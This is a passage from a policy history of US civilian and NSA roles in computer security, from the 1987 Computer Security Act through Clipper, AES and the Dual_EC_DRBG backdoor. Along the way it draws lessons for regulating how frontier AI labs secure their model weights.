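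Odom also warned that if NBS developed security for civilian computers while the NSA did the same for military ones, the government would pay twice for much the same work. Kammer disagreed, and said that the bill would remove a potential conflict between Commerce and the NSA. Duplication was a minor objection on the Congressional Budget Office's figures. The office estimated that NBS's larger role would cost $4 million to $5 million a year, at a time when the government spent more than $15 billion a year on computing. It expected other agencies to spend a further $20 million to $25 million in the first year, but on new plans and training courses, not on a second standards body.

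Latham answered the charge of military control by saying that civilian Cabinet members headed the NSDD-145 structure. They did, but the committee that wrote the policies and the official who approved the standards were both in the Defense Department. Odom wrote in a letter that each agency would decide for itself what was sensitive, and the Poindexter policy later confirmed this.

The administration's remaining argument was the foreign threat. Soviet scientists had said publicly that they searched American databases through networks in Canada and Europe, which was legal. Supporters of controls feared that an analyst could assemble a "mosaic" of secrets from thousands of unclassified items. A 1984 Pentagon paper concluded that databases saved Soviet military industries years of research, but it cited no evidence, according to Physics Today. In October 1986 the Senate Intelligence Committee,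 which had no stake in the NSA's bid for civilian computers, also described a "staggering loss" of sensitive information to hostile intelligence services through espionage and the theft of technology.

GAO accepted that there was a threat but still preferred civilian control. In *The Computer Security Act of 1987*, Socolar (1987) told a House subcommittee in February that the open-ended definition of "sensitive", combined with a structure dominated by the Defense Department and the NSA, gave the military a "worrisome" degree of control over civilian information. He supported H.R. 145 but cautioned that NBS would need much greater capability, and that a civilian agency could also be overzealous because the label "sensitive" leads to restrictions on access whoever applies it. He therefore wanted the bill to protect the Freedom of Information Act explicitly, and suggested that agencies give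 public notice and invite comment before labelling a system sensitive.

### The withdrawal and the bargain

Poindexter, the policy's author, had resigned by early 1987 over the Iran-contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. On 16 March his successor, Frank Carlucci, rescinded the policy after negotiations with the committees handling H.R. 145. The next day the White House chief of staff, Howard Baker, informed Brooks by letter, and Poindexter appeared before Brooks's committee and invoked the Fifth Amendment. The House science committee said the withdrawal was due in part to the opposition voiced at its hearings. But the White House was already under attack for secrecy and had little wish to defend an unpublished directive, so it is hard to say how much difference the opponents' arguments made by themselves.

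NSDD-145 remained in force. Later that year, Agres reported in *Fight Looms Over Control Of U.S. Data* that the administration had not revised it and that the NSA kept its leading role. He also quoted *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), a new study in which the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's technology advisers, asked whether a defence agency should control matters "central to civilian interests". The administration had withdrawn one policy but was free to write another, and supporters of H.R. 145 wanted the division of work set in statute.

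A letter of 12 May 1987 from James Miller, the director of OMB, set out the bargain that made the law possible. The administration wanted NBS to use the NSA's technical guidelines where they suited civilian needs. In return it agreed that NBS would treat those guidelines as advisory, and that the Commerce Secretary could issue different standards where civilian agencies needed them. An agency that thought a standard harmed national security could ask the president to review it. The House passed the bill on 22 June and the Senate on 21 December, and Reagan signed it on 8 January 1988.

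### The Act, clause by clause

The central clause of U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) gave NBS the job of writing standards to keep sensitive information on federal computers secure and private at a reasonable cost. NBS had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only "to the extent that the National Bureau of Standards determines" that they fitted the needs of those systems, so the civilian agency made the final technical judgement. NBS also had to coordinate with the NSA and other agencies to avoid duplicated work and to keep its standards as compatible as possible with those for classified systems.

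NBS sent its standards to the Commerce Secretary, who decided how far to make them compulsory. The president could reject or change a standard but could not delegate that power, and had to notify Congress and publish the decision in the Federal Register. These limits prevented a national security adviser from quietly overruling NBS. Agencies could adopt stricter rules than the Secretary's. The Secretary could grant waivers, for example where compliance would harm an agency's mission, but had to report them to Congress.

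Each agency had six months to identify its computers that held sensitive information and a year to write a security plan for each one. The agency sent each plan to NBS and the NSA for comment, and OMB could reject it. The law also required regular training for everyone who managed or used these computers.

The new Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board had a chairman and twelve other members: four from the computer and telecommunications industry, four outside experts with no ties to equipment makers, and four federal officials, at least one of them from the NSA. The board advised NBS and the Commerce Secretary but could not block a standard. It reported its findings to both of them and to OMB, the NSA's director and Congress. A House subcommittee paper from the year before, *Update on Computer Security Legislation* (1986), described the board as a civilian counterpart to the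 structure under NSDD-145.

The final section addressed the database companies' fears. It provided that the Act could not be read as authority for an agency to withhold material requested under the Freedom of Information Act, or to control information that was privately owned, public or open to disclosure. The House science committee explained that it had Lexis and Nexis in mind. Socolar got his protection for freedom of information, but the Act did not include the public notice he had suggested.

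| | NSDD-145 (1984) | Computer Security Act (1988) |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards for sensitive unclassified systems | NSA director approves them | NBS writes them, using NSA advice where it sees fit |
| Making a standard binding | Defense Secretary, under the steering group's policies | Commerce Secretary; the president may overrule in public |
| Checking an agency's security | NSA director may assess systems, with the agency head's consent to enter facilities | Agency writes a plan; NBS and NSA comment; OMB may reject it |
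| Classified systems | Same structure as for unclassified ones | Outside the Act |
| Private companies' own systems | Encouragement, advice and some help | Help from NBS on request |

### What the Act left alone

The Act applied to "Federal computer systems", which included computers that contractors, state agencies and others ran on the government's behalf to carry out a federal function. It did not cover a company's computers merely because the company sold to the government or held valuable technology. NBS could help private firms that asked, and the House science committee expected NBS standards to influence them strongly, but firms did not have to follow those standards on their own systems.

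It also excluded two groups of government systems. The first was computers used for intelligence, cryptology connected with national security, military command, weapons, and other direct military or intelligence missions, though routine payroll and office systems did not count. The second was systems run at all times under the rules for classified information, even if some of their contents were unclassified. The NSA kept its existing role in both groups, so Congress had taken back only the part of NSDD-145 that covered ordinary unclassified systems.

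The Act also did not settle what "sensitive" meant. It covered any unclassified information whose loss or misuse could harm the national interest, federal programmes or personal privacy, which is nearly as broad as Poindexter's definition. The IEEE's witness had complained of this while supporting the bill. Unlike Poindexter's definition, however, the Act's identified what agencies should protect without creating a new category of restricted information.

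Enforcement was weak. The House science committee stated that NBS would test whether its standards worked but would not police compliance. That oversight fell to OMB, whose only power under the Act was to reject an agency's plan. The Act set no penalty for an agency that ignored its own plan. Of the four tasks involved in protecting model weights, Congress clearly assigned only the writing of standards. It assigned compliance checks loosely, created no punishment for breaches, and left threat intelligence to the NSA's general duty to advise. The Act also did not name NSDD-145, and within about fifteen months the standards agency and the NSA had signed an agreement that reopened the question of who led.

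### How far the analogy with frontier labs holds

Advocates of civilian oversight of the labs can cite the Act as a precedent, but the critics of the 1980s were defending access to information, much of it already public. Dialog and Nexis existed for customers to search, so every restriction took something away from a legitimate reader. A frontier lab that keeps its weights private already denies them to outsiders, so if the government required it to use isolated servers or vet its staff, researchers and the public would lose no access to information. Soviet scientists broke no law by searching Dialog, whereas stealing weights is a crime under any policy. Simpson's and the IEEE's arguments therefore do little to show that the NSA should not write rules for storing weights.

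Their arguments become strong again when a rule covers how a model is used, not just how it is stored. In 1986 Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, argued that letting a foreigner search a database on a powerful computer amounted to exporting the computer's power and should need a licence. He admitted that existing law might not allow this. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 rested on a similar idea and met a similar legal objection. A demand that labs hand over customer records to help catch distillation would resemble the visit to Mead. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so a rule that treated all capable weights as sensitive would restrict information that people now use freely.

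The two kinds of rule can also merge over time. NSDD-145 began as a response to interception and hacking, and its text imposed no requirements on private companies. Within two years, officials were discussing software to monitor what people looked up on Nexis. A law on weights could guard against this better than the directive did, because a weight file is a definite object that a statute can name, while "sensitive information" had no clear boundary. Training methods and research on model security would be harder to define, and trying to protect them would revive most of the 1980s dispute.

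The complaints about procedure apply almost unchanged to labs, since they concern how officials make a rule, not what it protects. A company cannot criticise a standard it is not allowed to read. Berman's point about redress is stronger for a private lab than it was for federal agencies under NSDD-145, because those agencies could at least take a disagreement to the White House. Giving the NSA power to inspect labs would also go well beyond the 1984 directive, under which it needed permission to enter even another government department's building.

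The precedent offers little legal authority for securing model weights. Brooks could accuse the White House of overriding a statute because the Brooks Act already made the Commerce Department responsible for federal computer standards. No equivalent law gives NIST authority over how a private company stores its weights, and the 1988 Act expressly created no power over privately owned information. The precedent supports the principle that a civilian agency should lead on civilian systems, but Congress would have to pass a new law to apply that principle to the labs.

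The comparison is least favourable to the civilian side on expertise. NBS could teach agencies to change their passwords and train their staff without access to secrets. Labs that already have those basics need protection from the best-equipped states, about which the NSA knows far more than NIST. The Act offers one way to handle this: it required the civilian agency to use the NSA's knowledge but left it free to reject the NSA's conclusions. That freedom helps only if the civilian agency employs people who can tell good advice from bad, and GAO warned in 1987 that NBS was not capable enough for the job it was about to receive.

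## 1989 to 2001: the division of labour is tested by the Clipper chip

The Computer Security Act gave NBS, which became NIST later in 1988, the final technical judgement on security standards for most civilian government computers. In March 1989 NIST's acting director, Raymond Kammer, and the NSA's director, Admiral William Studeman, signed an agreement on how their agencies would carry out the Act. By the end of May 1994 NIST had issued standards for electronic signatures and telephone encryption that the NSA had designed. The telephone standard included a way for the government to listen in.

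### The 1989 agreement

*Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1994) reprints the agreement, much of which restated the Act. But NIST also promised to ask for the NSA's help on "all matters" of cryptography, and to accept the NSA's ratings of secure computer systems without retesting the systems. The two agencies set up a Technical Working Group with three members from each. Before NIST disclosed any new technique for protecting sensitive information, the group had to check that the technique was consistent with national security. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense, and it could go on to the president through the National Security Council. NIST could not act on the matter until the dispute was resolved.

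Milton Socolar of GAO, who had supported the Act in 1987, told a House subcommittee in May 1989 that NIST appeared to have granted the NSA more than the consulting role Congress intended. Socolar (1989) pointed out in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* that the Act let only the president overrule a standard, and only in public. The agreement allowed the NSA to stop a project before Congress or the public knew it existed. Socolar also noticed that the agreement listed research for the NSA but none for NIST. He accepted that a determined Commerce Secretary might keep control regardless of the wording.

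The agencies replied in December 1989 that NIST was in charge and the NSA only advised. They wrote that the appeal route covered a narrow class of research proposals, mostly in cryptography, whose public development could harm national security. They argued that an objection at the end would come too late because NIST involved the public years before it issued a standard. Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director, later likewise told the Office of Technology Assessment that the technology would already be "out" by the time NIST announced a proposed standard. The argument is serious because nobody can recall a published cipher. But the agencies' letter also said that Commerce would never act while an unresolved technical issue might harm national security, so the NSA could hold up a project by continuing to object.

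Neither agency ever used the appeal process, and officials from both cited this as evidence of a good relationship. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that an arrangement could satisfy both agencies without meeting Congress's expectations. The process may also have gone unused because NIST gave way before disputes reached an appeal, as the history of the signature standard suggests it sometimes did.

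### Money, staff and a new directive

NIST had little with which to resist. The Office of Technology Assessment published these figures for its computer security work.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Paid by other agencies | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $1.1 million | $0.4 million | 16 |
| 1989 | $2.7 million | $0.8 million | 33 |
| 1992 | $3.4 million | $2.3 million | 35 |
| 1994 | $4.4 million | $2.0 million | 38 (estimate) |

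The Congressional Budget Office had expected the Act to cost NBS $4 million to $5 million a year, a sum that Congress did not appropriate until 1994. Most of the money from other agencies came from the Defense Department, which in 1992 was paying for up to 40 per cent of the civilian programme. An exact comparison with the NSA is impossible because its budget and headcount were secret, but outsiders put its workforce in the tens of thousands. A NIST representative told GAO that the agency could not develop or evaluate ciphers for federal standards without help.

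*Computers at Risk* (1991), a National Academies committee report, recommended a single new organisation to improve computer security outside government. It judged existing agencies, including these two, "poorly suited" to represent private users.

On paper, the president accepted the division that Congress had made. On 5 July 1990 George H. W. Bush signed National Security Directive 42 (NSD-42), which replaced NSDD-145 except for some continuing work on telecommunications. The directive, the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990), kept the NSA's director as national manager, with power to approve security standards for national security systems, but expressly gave no authority to issue standards for other systems. The Commerce Secretary, whom NSDD-145 had left off its steering group, joined the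 senior policy committee for national security systems. NSD-42 remained in force until 2026.

The directive was classified. NIST (1991) explained the new arrangement to federal agencies in a bulletin, but had to refer them to rules that many of their staff could not read. The government released all but about two paragraphs of the directive in April 1992, after a request from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a campaign group.

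NIST did win one small point. House committee staff wanted civilian agencies to go through NIST when asking the NSA to assess a foreign threat to their computers. In February 1990 the Commerce Department called that step pointless, since NIST knew nothing about foreign spies. A year later, NIST told agencies in a bulletin to contact it first with enquiries about assessments of unclassified systems.

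### The Digital Signature Standard

A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. RSA, the public-key system from MIT, could both sign and encrypt, so two strangers could use it to exchange the secret key for a private conversation. The NSA did not object to signatures, but it did not want a federal standard that spread strong encryption.

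NIST's predecessor invited proposals for a public-key standard in 1982 but dropped the project at the NSA's request, according to GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993). NIST tried again in 1989 through the new working group. NIST's members preferred RSA because it was a published method that would handle both signatures and key exchange. The NSA took seven months to brief them on its own work, excluded RSA, and offered a method that could only sign. NIST proposed that method as the Digital Signature Standard (DSS) in August 1991. F. Lynn McNulty, a NIST official, later told Congress that NIST had "wanted a technology that did signatures—and nothing else—very well."

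NIST had another reason to avoid RSA, which was patented. It wanted a standard that anyone could use without paying. McNulty insisted that NIST had made the final decision and pointed out that the NSA had approved the DSS for some classified data. The NSA also objected that the working group's minutes, which CPSR obtained through a lawsuit, gave an incomplete picture of the talks. But patents are a weaker explanation for a second episode from 1989, when NIST wanted to publish a standard for generating unpredictable DES keys. According to a NIST memorandum that GAO cites, the NSA's main worry was that the standard would help private companies build stronger systems. The NSA withheld its help, and NIST dropped the idea.

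About 90 of the public comments on the DSS opposed it and 13 supported it. Many firms had already built RSA into their products and would now have to support two methods. Cryptographers complained that the modulus, the main number in the system, was only 512 bits long, and a GAO witness doubted that such a weak standard would serve any practical purpose. The advisory board that Congress had created in the 1987 Act called for a national review of cryptography before any decision. In response to the public criticism, NIST strengthened the DSS by raising the maximum modulus to 1,024 bits. It issued the standard in May 1994 without waiting for the review, and the standard still offered no encryption.

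The NSA also improved a related standard. Before signing a long message, a computer condenses it into a short digest. NIST had issued an NSA method for doing this in 1993. NSA researchers then found a flaw in the method, and NIST announced a correction in April 1994. Four years later, two French cryptographers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack that worked much better on the original method than on the corrected one.

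### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Officials feared that criminals would buy it. The NSA already had an alternative, which NIST had rejected in 1990 because the cipher was secret and could not run in software. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced this alternative as the Clipper chip, and the president directed the Commerce Department to write a standard for it. AT&T recalled its DES devices and agreed to sell a version with Clipper inside.

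The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. On key length alone, a search would take 2^24 times as long as for DES, or nearly 17 million times. The contractor that programmed the chips gave each one a serial number and a permanent "unit key". It split every unit key into two shares, which gave the key only when combined:

unit key = share 1 ⊕ share 2

NIST held one share of the unit key and an office of the Treasury held the other. This is "key escrow", the deposit of a key with a third party. Neither could work out anything about the key from its share alone.

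At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a new session key to encrypt the conversation. Each chip then sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) breaks down the field as follows.

| Part of the access field | Length | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's serial number | 32 bits | Identifies the unit key to request |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Opens the call |
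| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip test the field |

The chip encrypted the whole block again with a "family key" that all the chips shared. A wiretap then took four steps:

1. Agents recorded the call and its access field, and opened the field with the family key.
2. They sent the serial number, with proof of their legal authority, to NIST and the Treasury, which each returned a share.
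3. They combined the shares into the unit key and used it to decrypt the session key.
4. They decrypted the conversation with the session key.

The scheme depended on callers sending a genuine access field, so a receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had accepted one.

### Forging the access field

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way round that check and described it in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994). NSA staff had given him sample cards that used the same escrow system for computer data, and had agreed that he could publish what he learned.

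Blaze started from how little the receiving chip could check. It did not have the other chip's unit key, so it could not verify the encrypted session key in the field, and it had no list of valid serial numbers. It could only compute the expected checksum from the session key and a starting value that both chips held, and compare this with the 16 bits in the field. Blaze confirmed this by experiment. The card rejected a field if he changed any single bit or reused it with a new session key.

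A 16-bit checksum has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. When a chip decrypts a random 128-bit block with the family key, the contents are effectively random too, so the checksum is right once in 65,536 times. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/2^16)^n

The chance of finding a block that the chip accepts passes one half at about 45,000 attempts and reaches 63 per cent at 65,536 (2^16), which is also the average number needed. A cheat does not have to know Skipjack, the family key or the checksum formula. He feeds random blocks to his own card until it accepts one, then sends that block to the other party. The other chip accepts it too, and the call goes ahead with full encryption. Agents who open the field find a meaningless serial number and a session key that does not decrypt the call.

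NIST replied, correctly, that the flaw did not weaken the protection for the people on the call. It also quoted Blaze's draft, which put the search at 28 minutes, too long a delay before a phone call but not before sending an email or storing a file. A small design change could have closed this gap: a 32-bit checksum would have multiplied the work by 65,536, extending the search to about three and a half years. NIST also argued that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap had easier options, such as encrypting the message with another product first. That made Blaze's attack less important, but it also supported the critics who doubted that Clipper would catch careful criminals.

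In 1993, the government had arranged for five outside experts to review Skipjack's secret design. They included Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES, and they reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut through the cipher. Nobody has publicly proved them wrong. The mistake was in the rules for using the cipher, and an outsider found it by experimenting with a finished card. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a more open inspection could have dealt with such problems before the government issued the standard.

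### Why few people bought it

The FBI argued that Clipper was needed because good encryption would soon be common. Kammer told Congress in 1994 that some experts expected most digital telecommunications to be encrypted within ten years. Courts could still authorise wiretaps, but agents would record only noise. James Kallstrom, a senior FBI agent, stressed that investigators often needed to understand a call while it was happening to prevent a violent crime. Supporters argued that Clipper would give honest users a cipher stronger than DES and leave wiretap law unchanged. Splitting the keys between two agencies was meant to stop a single corrupt official from listening in.

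These were reasonable aims, but the scheme was voluntary, so it could catch criminals only if Clipper became so common that they used it without thinking. The design gave buyers reasons to avoid it. Companies could not inspect the cipher or implement it in software, and foreign customers had no reason to let two US agencies hold their keys. Both escrow agents also belonged to the executive branch, so splitting the keys between them did not protect anyone against an administration that wanted to abuse the system.

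NIST received comments on the proposed standard from 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Almost all the comments were negative, but the Commerce Department approved the standard in February 1994. Diffie objected that a Defense agency now had effective control of a Commerce standard, since the NSA held the secret documents that defined it. EPIC blames the 1989 working group for both Clipper and the DSS. The NSA's director confirmed that the FBI had often attended the group's meetings and had used them to ask for the NSA's help in finding a way to read encrypted calls. But the White House ordered the adoption of Clipper, and even a stronger NIST could not have refused.

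By June 1994 NIST had keys in escrow for 17,000 programmed chips, a figure that does not show how many people were using them. AT&T was the only company ever to make a full product with the chip. Each unit cost more than $1,000, and the government had promised to buy a significant quantity. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run, two and a half times what it spent on all its computer security work in 1994. The government eventually gave up on the chip, and in 1998 the NSA published Skipjack, the chip's encryption algorithm.

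### Export control moves to Commerce

Export controls gave the government more influence over encryption than a voluntary standard did. It treated most encryption products as munitions, which nobody could export without a State Department licence. The NSA reviewed each product's technology and kept the detailed criteria secret. From 1992, mass-market software could get a quicker review if it used certain ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. EFF's 1998 machine would have found such a key in about six seconds on average. Companies did not want to make a separate, weaker version for export, so the rules also limited the security of products sold in the United States.

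In January 1992 the State Department proposed moving mass-market encryption software to the Commerce Department's more lenient export control list, because it thought such widely available products were impossible to control. The NSA appealed to a senior State Department official, and the proposal failed. Software companies estimated that by 1997 the American share of the foreign market could be worth $3 billion to $6 billion a year. The NSA's director, Admiral Mike McConnell, replied that the agency's intelligence work depended on understanding foreign communications, and that export controls helped preserve that ability. The Office of Technology Assessment found little public evidence on how well the controls worked for this purpose.

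Congress asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to study cryptography policy as a whole. Most members of the study committee received security clearances and classified briefings. The committee's 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, recommended looser export controls and concluded that the country could debate the policy properly without classified information. That conclusion matters because officials had often answered critics by citing secrets they could not disclose.

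President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list by executive order in November 1996, but the Defense Department still reviewed applications, and the Justice Department gained a say for the first time. For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys only if they promised to develop systems for recovering keys, an idea close to escrow. Commerce did not allow most retail encryption to be exported freely until January 2000, and even then exporters had to submit their products for a technical review. Companies got most of the freedom they wanted only with this change in policy, just over three years after a civilian department took over the licences.

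### Bernstein and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, a cipher he had designed, along with its source code. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the First Amendment protected the code as it would protect an article.

In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in San Francisco, agreed that source code was speech. She later struck down the State Department's licensing rules as applied to source code, and in 1997 the Commerce rules that had replaced them. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel upheld her ruling by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers exchange ideas in source code, so the licence was a restraint on speech before publication. Such a restraint needs strict safeguards, but the Commerce rules set no firm deadline for a decision, put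 no clear limits on what officials could refuse and provided no proper court review.

The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then relaxed its export rules in January 2000, and the case ended in 2003 without a final decision on the constitutional question. Another federal appeals court had held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but left open whether the export rules violated that protection.

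Anyone who wants to publish model weights could borrow Bernstein's argument, though it fits weights less well than source code. The 1999 panel limited its reasoning to source code, which people write for other people to read, and did not extend it to the machine-readable form of a program. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. The argument hardly applies to rules on how a lab stores its private weights, because those rules stop nobody from speaking. The panel's objections to procedure apply more easily to weights. A licensing office with secret criteria and no deadline would be open to challenge whether it belonged to Commerce or to the NSA.

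### The contest for a new cipher

By 1997 DES was 20 years old and near its end. NIST could have asked the NSA for a replacement, but after Clipper few people outside government would have trusted it. That January NIST announced an open contest for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and it asked for public comment on the rules before inviting entries in September.

Anyone in the world could enter. A cipher had to encrypt blocks of 128 bits with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and the winner had to be free for everyone to use. Designers had to publish a full specification and explain their choices, which IBM had not done for DES. NIST received 21 entries and accepted 15 as complete. It then relied on the entrants and other cryptographers to attack them. At the first conference, in August 1998, researchers presented a break of MAGENTA, the entry from Deutsche Telekom. A second conference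 followed in Rome, and in August 1999 NIST cut the field to five:

- MARS, from an IBM team that included Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES
- RC6, from RSA Laboratories
- Rijndael, from the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen
- Serpent, from a British, Israeli and Norwegian team that included Biham, who had helped to reveal differential cryptanalysis
- Twofish, from a team led by the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier

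The NSA did not enter a cipher. At NIST's request, NSA engineers simulated the five finalists in hardware and published the speeds. The agency also advised that any of the five would be secure enough for unclassified government data. This was close to the advisory role that Congress had described in 1987. NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000, judging in a public report that all five were adequately secure and that Rijndael offered the best combination of security, speed and flexibility. The Commerce Department issued the standard in November 2001. EFF's machine would need about 60 billion billion years, on average, to find a 128-bit key.

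Because NIST chose a foreign design, it was hard to claim that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. In 2003 the NSA approved AES for classified information, including Top Secret information when used with its longer keys. NIST won this confidence with a small staff because the contest gave leading academic cryptographers a reason to do much of the work.

NIST could use part of this method to write a rule for securing model weights, by publishing a draft, paying outside teams to attack trial systems built to it, and revising the draft in public. But a cipher is unusually well suited to open testing, because its security should depend only on the key and anyone with a computer can try to break it. A data centre's security also depends on its guards, staff and suppliers, and a lab cannot let the public test whether its engineers would take bribes. By 1997 academics were close enough to the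 NSA in cipher design to judge the entries themselves, whereas much of what is known about how states recruit insiders or tamper with hardware remains secret. The contest also took almost five years, and a lab may train several generations of models in that time.

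## 2002 to 2022: a weakened standard, leaked hacking tools and a new civilian agency

In 2002, Congress replaced the Computer Security Act with the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), but kept NIST in charge of security standards for federal systems other than national security systems. NIST must consult the NSA and other agencies to avoid conflicting rules. In 2006, NIST used its standard-setting authority to publish a random-number generator that the NSA had supplied and had very probably weakened on purpose.

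### Binding orders for civilian computers

FISMA made NIST's standards harder to avoid by ending the Commerce Secretary's power to waive compulsory ones. It also required agencies to report on their security every year and their inspectors general to check it. The excluded systems were much the same as in 1988. NIST wrote the guidelines for identifying them, but had to work with the Defense Department and the NSA.

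The *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014* (FISMA) gave the job of ordering urgent repairs to the Secretary of Homeland Security rather than a technical agency. The Secretary could issue "binding operational directives", which the act defines as a "compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat. This power does not cover national security systems, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have their own arrangements. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took over the work when Congress created it in November 2018.

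In September 2017 the department used one of these directives to order civilian agencies to find and remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. In another, in November 2021, CISA published a list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting and generally gave agencies two weeks to fix new ones. Two months later President Biden gave the NSA's director a similar power over national security systems, and told the NSA and Homeland Security to share their directives with each other.

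CISA's experience shows that a civilian agency can set deadlines and act quickly on a threat. But CISA gives its orders to federal departments, which answer to the same president, and it cannot fine them. A private lab could refuse an order and go to court, so giving labs such orders would require a new statute.

### How Dual_EC_DRBG could be predicted

Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers. A computer usually gathers a little real randomness and stretches it with a generator, which keeps a secret number called its state. The generator repeatedly uses the state to produce an output and then a new state. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later output. A web server sends some outputs openly when it starts an encrypted connection, and it may use the next ones to make the connection's secret key.

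NIST's standard of June 2006 specified four generators. The NSA had contributed two of them, including the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, or Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation. A rule defines how to add points, so a computer can also multiply a point P by a whole number s to get sP, the sum of s copies of P. This multiplication is easy, but nobody has published a practical way to find s from P and sP.

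The standard fixes two points, P and Q. If the state is s₁ and x( ) means "take the first coordinate", then

r₁ = x(s₁Q)

s₂ = x(s₁P)

The generator removes the top 16 bits of the 256-bit number r₁ and outputs the other 240. Its next state is s₂.

Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007, showed what happens if somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can attack the generator in four steps:

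1. Take one output and try each of the 2^16, or 65,536, possible values of the missing 16 bits.
2. Use the curve's equation to find the second coordinate for each value. This gives a candidate for the point s₁Q. (The equation allows two answers that differ in sign, but either will do.)
3. Multiply the candidate by d. For the right one, d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P.
4. Take the first coordinate of the result, which is the next state, s₂. Compute the next output from it and compare this with what the victim sends, to rule out the wrong guesses.

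A user who sees only P and Q cannot calculate the secret multiplier d, but whoever chooses the points can pick d first and use it to derive one point from the other. The two Microsoft researchers pointed out that the standard contained no explanation of where Q came from. They did not accuse the NSA of having picked d first.

### What NIST knew before the warning

NIST had asked about Q three years before the talk. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces the standard's history from released documents and emails. (Bernstein is the Daniel Bernstein who had sued over export rules as a student.) In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked Don Johnson, a colleague on an industry standards committee, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is the secret an attacker would need. Johnson added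 that Q could have been generated in a way that left nobody with the private key, but that the NSA had rejected this idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later wrote that he had missed the significance of the answer.

In 2005, members of the industry committee raised the possibility of a backdoor. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification. NIST then added instructions for users who preferred their own points, but advised against using such points and refused to certify products that did.

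NIST had a second reason to drop the generator. In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that some of the generator's outputs were measurably more likely than others. Two Dutch researchers improved on this result in May. Discarding more bits of each output would have fixed the problem and also closed the backdoor, since each extra missing bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker must make. NIST left the output unchanged at the NSA's urging. The generator was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

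NIST deferred partly because nobody on its staff had expertise in elliptic curves. In one draft on the generator's security, Kelsey asked for help from someone who understood the subject and admitted, "I'm really blowing smoke here."

The 2007 talk made the problem public, and Schneier on Security's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* brought it to a wider audience that November. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, and it kept the generator. It had revised the standard in March 2007. Before the revision, software could often defeat the attack by mixing fresh data into the generator's state. The revision added a step that made the attack work again if the attacker could guess that data. The step's official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if somebody stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that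 would have done this without helping an attacker.

### The 2013 disclosures and the tests that followed

In September 2013 three news organisations published details from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had copied. The reports described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence technical standards. In memos, the agency called the effort to get one standard adopted internationally "a challenge in finesse". The reports did not name Dual_EC_DRBG, but they described a 2006 standard in which two Microsoft researchers had found a flaw, and only Dual_EC_DRBG fits that description. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in the company's encryption software.

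NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG within days of the first reports and withdrew it in April 2014. The extent of its use is disputed. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) says it was not widely used because experts already distrusted it. Yet more than 50 certified products included it, many of them only as an option.

A team that included Bernstein also tested whether the attack would work on real software. Nobody outside the NSA knew d for the official points, so the team put its own points, for which it knew d, into four widely used software libraries for securing web connections. The table shows the maximum time its cluster of 16 processors needed to recover the state.

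| Software | What the attacker has to guess | Longest search |
|---|---|---|
| RSA Security's library, C version | 16 bits | About 2 seconds |
| RSA Security's library, Java version | 32 bits | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft's library, several connections observed | 32 bits | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft's library, one connection observed | About 34 bits | 3 hours |
| OpenSSL, with a bug repaired | 16 bits and the exact microsecond | 83 minutes, or longer if other details are unknown |

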